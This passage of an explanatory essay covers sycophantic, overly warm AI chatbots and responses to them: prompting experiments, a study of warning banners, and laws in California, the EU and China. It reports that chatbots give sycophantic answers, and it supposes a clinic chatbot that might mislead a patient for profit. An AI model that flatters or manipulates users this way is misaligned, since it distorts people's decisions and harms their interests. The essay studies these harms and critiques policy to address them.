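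Instructing an already trained model helps less. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply, its score on general knowledge fell from 73% to 62%. Telling it to be warm only when the content was emotional avoided this loss. But with the best of their eight prompts, it still gave the sycophantic answer in 89% of test cases.

Developers can also withdraw a change that goes wrong. According to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, public concern has led companies including OpenAI to reverse updates that made their chatbots more agreeable. But people have to notice the problem first, and blatant flattery is easier to notice than a rise of a few points in medical errors. Letting users choose their chatbot's style is unlikely to be enough, given how many chose the sycophantic one.

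### Warning labels and the law

Lawmakers have often turned to disclosure. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers "companion chatbots", which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. As enacted, it required operators to tell users that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think it was. Operators always had to tell users they knew were children, and by default had to repeat the notice at least every three hours with a reminder to take a break.

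In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested a similar notice. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a sycophantic AI. Throughout the chat, some saw a banner with the words "This chatbot is AI, not human." It had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The notice could still serve its main purpose, which is to correct people who think they are talking to a person.

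Other participants saw a banner warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong. They trusted it less and thought it less objective, but felt just as understood and cared for. They were about as sure that they had been in the right, and no more willing to apologise or make amends. The results don't rule out a small reduction, of up to about 0.2 standard deviations, in how right people felt, but they show that a warning can lower trust in an adviser without clearly reducing its influence. The chatbot may influence people by making them feel cared for, which the warning didn't change, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

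California has since gone beyond notices for children. SB 1119, signed on 10 September 2026, amended the section of SB 243 that requires them (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). Lecher (*California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026) reports that the new law imposes time limits for minors and requires safety plans, built-in mental-health resources and alerts to parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the law. These measures may protect children from serious harm, but they do little for an adult who gives too much weight to a warm chatbot's medical advice.

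The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses manipulation of adults as well. Article 5 bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if people make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It might well cover a chatbot that feigned affection to sell the patient an unnecessary operation, but probably not one whose friendly tone makes her slightly too trusting.

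China's rules come closest to naming manufactured warmth as a problem. They took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover services that imitate human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. As Latham & Watkins explain in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers must not cater excessively to users, induce emotional dependence, or use emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. Fines are at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which a large company could easily afford, but in serious cases the authorities can also order a provider to stop offering the service.

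The Chinese rules exclude customer service and question-answering systems that don't provide continuing emotional interaction, and SB 243 excludes chatbots used only for customer service. The clinic's chatbot might be exempt from both, although the clinic has a more obvious motive to mislead the patient than most companion app operators do. Rules on advice would make more sense if they depended on what the operator stands to gain rather than on whether the chatbot offers companionship. A rule could require the clinic to tell the patient, next to the recommendation, that it earns money if she has the operation. She could then recognise advice that went against the clinic's interest, though the experiments on disclosure suggest that many patients would still not sufficiently discount advice that served the clinic.
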